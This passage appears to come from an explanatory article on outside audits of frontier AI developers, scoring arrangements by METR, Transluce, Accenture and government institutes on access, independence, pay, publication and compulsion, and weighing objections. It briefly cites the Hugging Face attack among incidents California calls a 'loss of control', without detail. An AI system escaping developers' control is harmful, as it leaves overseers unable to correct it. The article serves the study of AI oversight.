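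Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They call this level the peak of current practice. AAL-2 requires more access and a broader look at the company, and they consider it a realistic near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the top two levels. An outside evaluator therefore can't currently promise that a company has no hidden model.

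Five conditions are especially important for unreleased models:

- **Access:** auditors can examine the models, the records and the staff they need.
- **Independence:** they have no other business with the company, and the company can't shop around for a friendly auditor.
- **Pay:** their income doesn't depend on pleasing the company.
- **Freedom to publish:** the company can correct errors and protect real secrets but can't suppress a conclusion.
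- **Power to compel:** the company can't refuse the audit or walk away from it.

Brundage and colleagues' principles address the first four. To get companies to accept audits, they rely largely on incentives, such as insurers' demands and conditions in government contracts.

The table gives each arrangement a rough score based on its known terms. A 2 means the arrangement largely meets the condition, a 1 means it partly does, and a 0 means it barely does or doesn't at all. The table uses Transluce to represent OpenAI's programme because Transluce's terms are the clearest.

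| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Pay | Freedom to publish | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | 1: internal models and information from the companies | 1: needs the companies' goodwill | 2: METR takes no payment | 1: no veto, but redactions and silent exit | 0 |
| British and American institutes | 1: what the company submits | 2: no commercial ties | 2: public money | 1: some results appear | 0 |
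| Hugging Face investigation | 1: six days on site | 1: at OpenAI's invitation | 2: METR takes no payment | At least 1: detailed findings appeared | 0 |
| METR inside Anthropic | 2: close to an employee's | 1: Anthropic chose it | 2: METR takes no payment | 1: no veto, but heavy redactions in November | 0 |
| Accenture inside Anthropic | 1: limited so far | 0: existing business partner | 0: Anthropic pays | 0 or 1: limited so far | 0 |
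| Transluce inside OpenAI | 1: selected models and records | 1: OpenAI approves its staff | 2: OpenAI covers only computing and workspace | 0 for internal-only models, 1 for others | 0 |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because auditors who can't see the best model are not much use, even if they are unpaid. The zeros in the last column matter most when a company wants to hide something. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but for now a company can decline every arrangement in the table.

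Courts and regulators can force companies to disclose information. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. The state can use such a lawsuit to demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. The Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an investigation of AI developers, can also demand documents. But officials have to know what to ask for, and much of what they collect may stay confidential.

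### Objections to outside audits

Companies worry that evaluators will leak secrets or lose them to hackers. Evaluators are attractive targets, and METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company can reduce this risk by making evaluators work in its offices and on its computers, as Anthropic does. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

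Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest developers. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, less than a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. Audits also take up the time of the company's researchers, which may be harder to spare than money. Deciding who should pay is more difficult. An auditor who depends on the company's fees has a reason to be lenient, and one who depends on donations may run out of money. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but no such system exists yet.

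An unpaid evaluator can still become too close to a company. METR admits that it relies on good working relationships, which affected which redactions it challenged in the Frontier Risk Report. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A reader commented below the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". A company may also try to buy an outside group. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the offer down.

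Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and waiting periods. These rules would help with conflicts over money and jobs, but only requiring companies to accept audits could remove auditors' fear of losing access.

Qualified people are also in short supply. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and he expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, welcomes the arrangement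 as exactly the oversight people have been asking for.

Krell is right that six people can't check everything, but they can deter a company from hiding things if they choose where to look and the company can't predict their choice. AI could help them read more, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found its work unreliable. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme to bring in more auditors without lowering standards. For now, a mistake in METR's methods could mislead the public about several companies at once, because METR has taken part in half the arrangements in the table and is one of OpenAI's four assessors.
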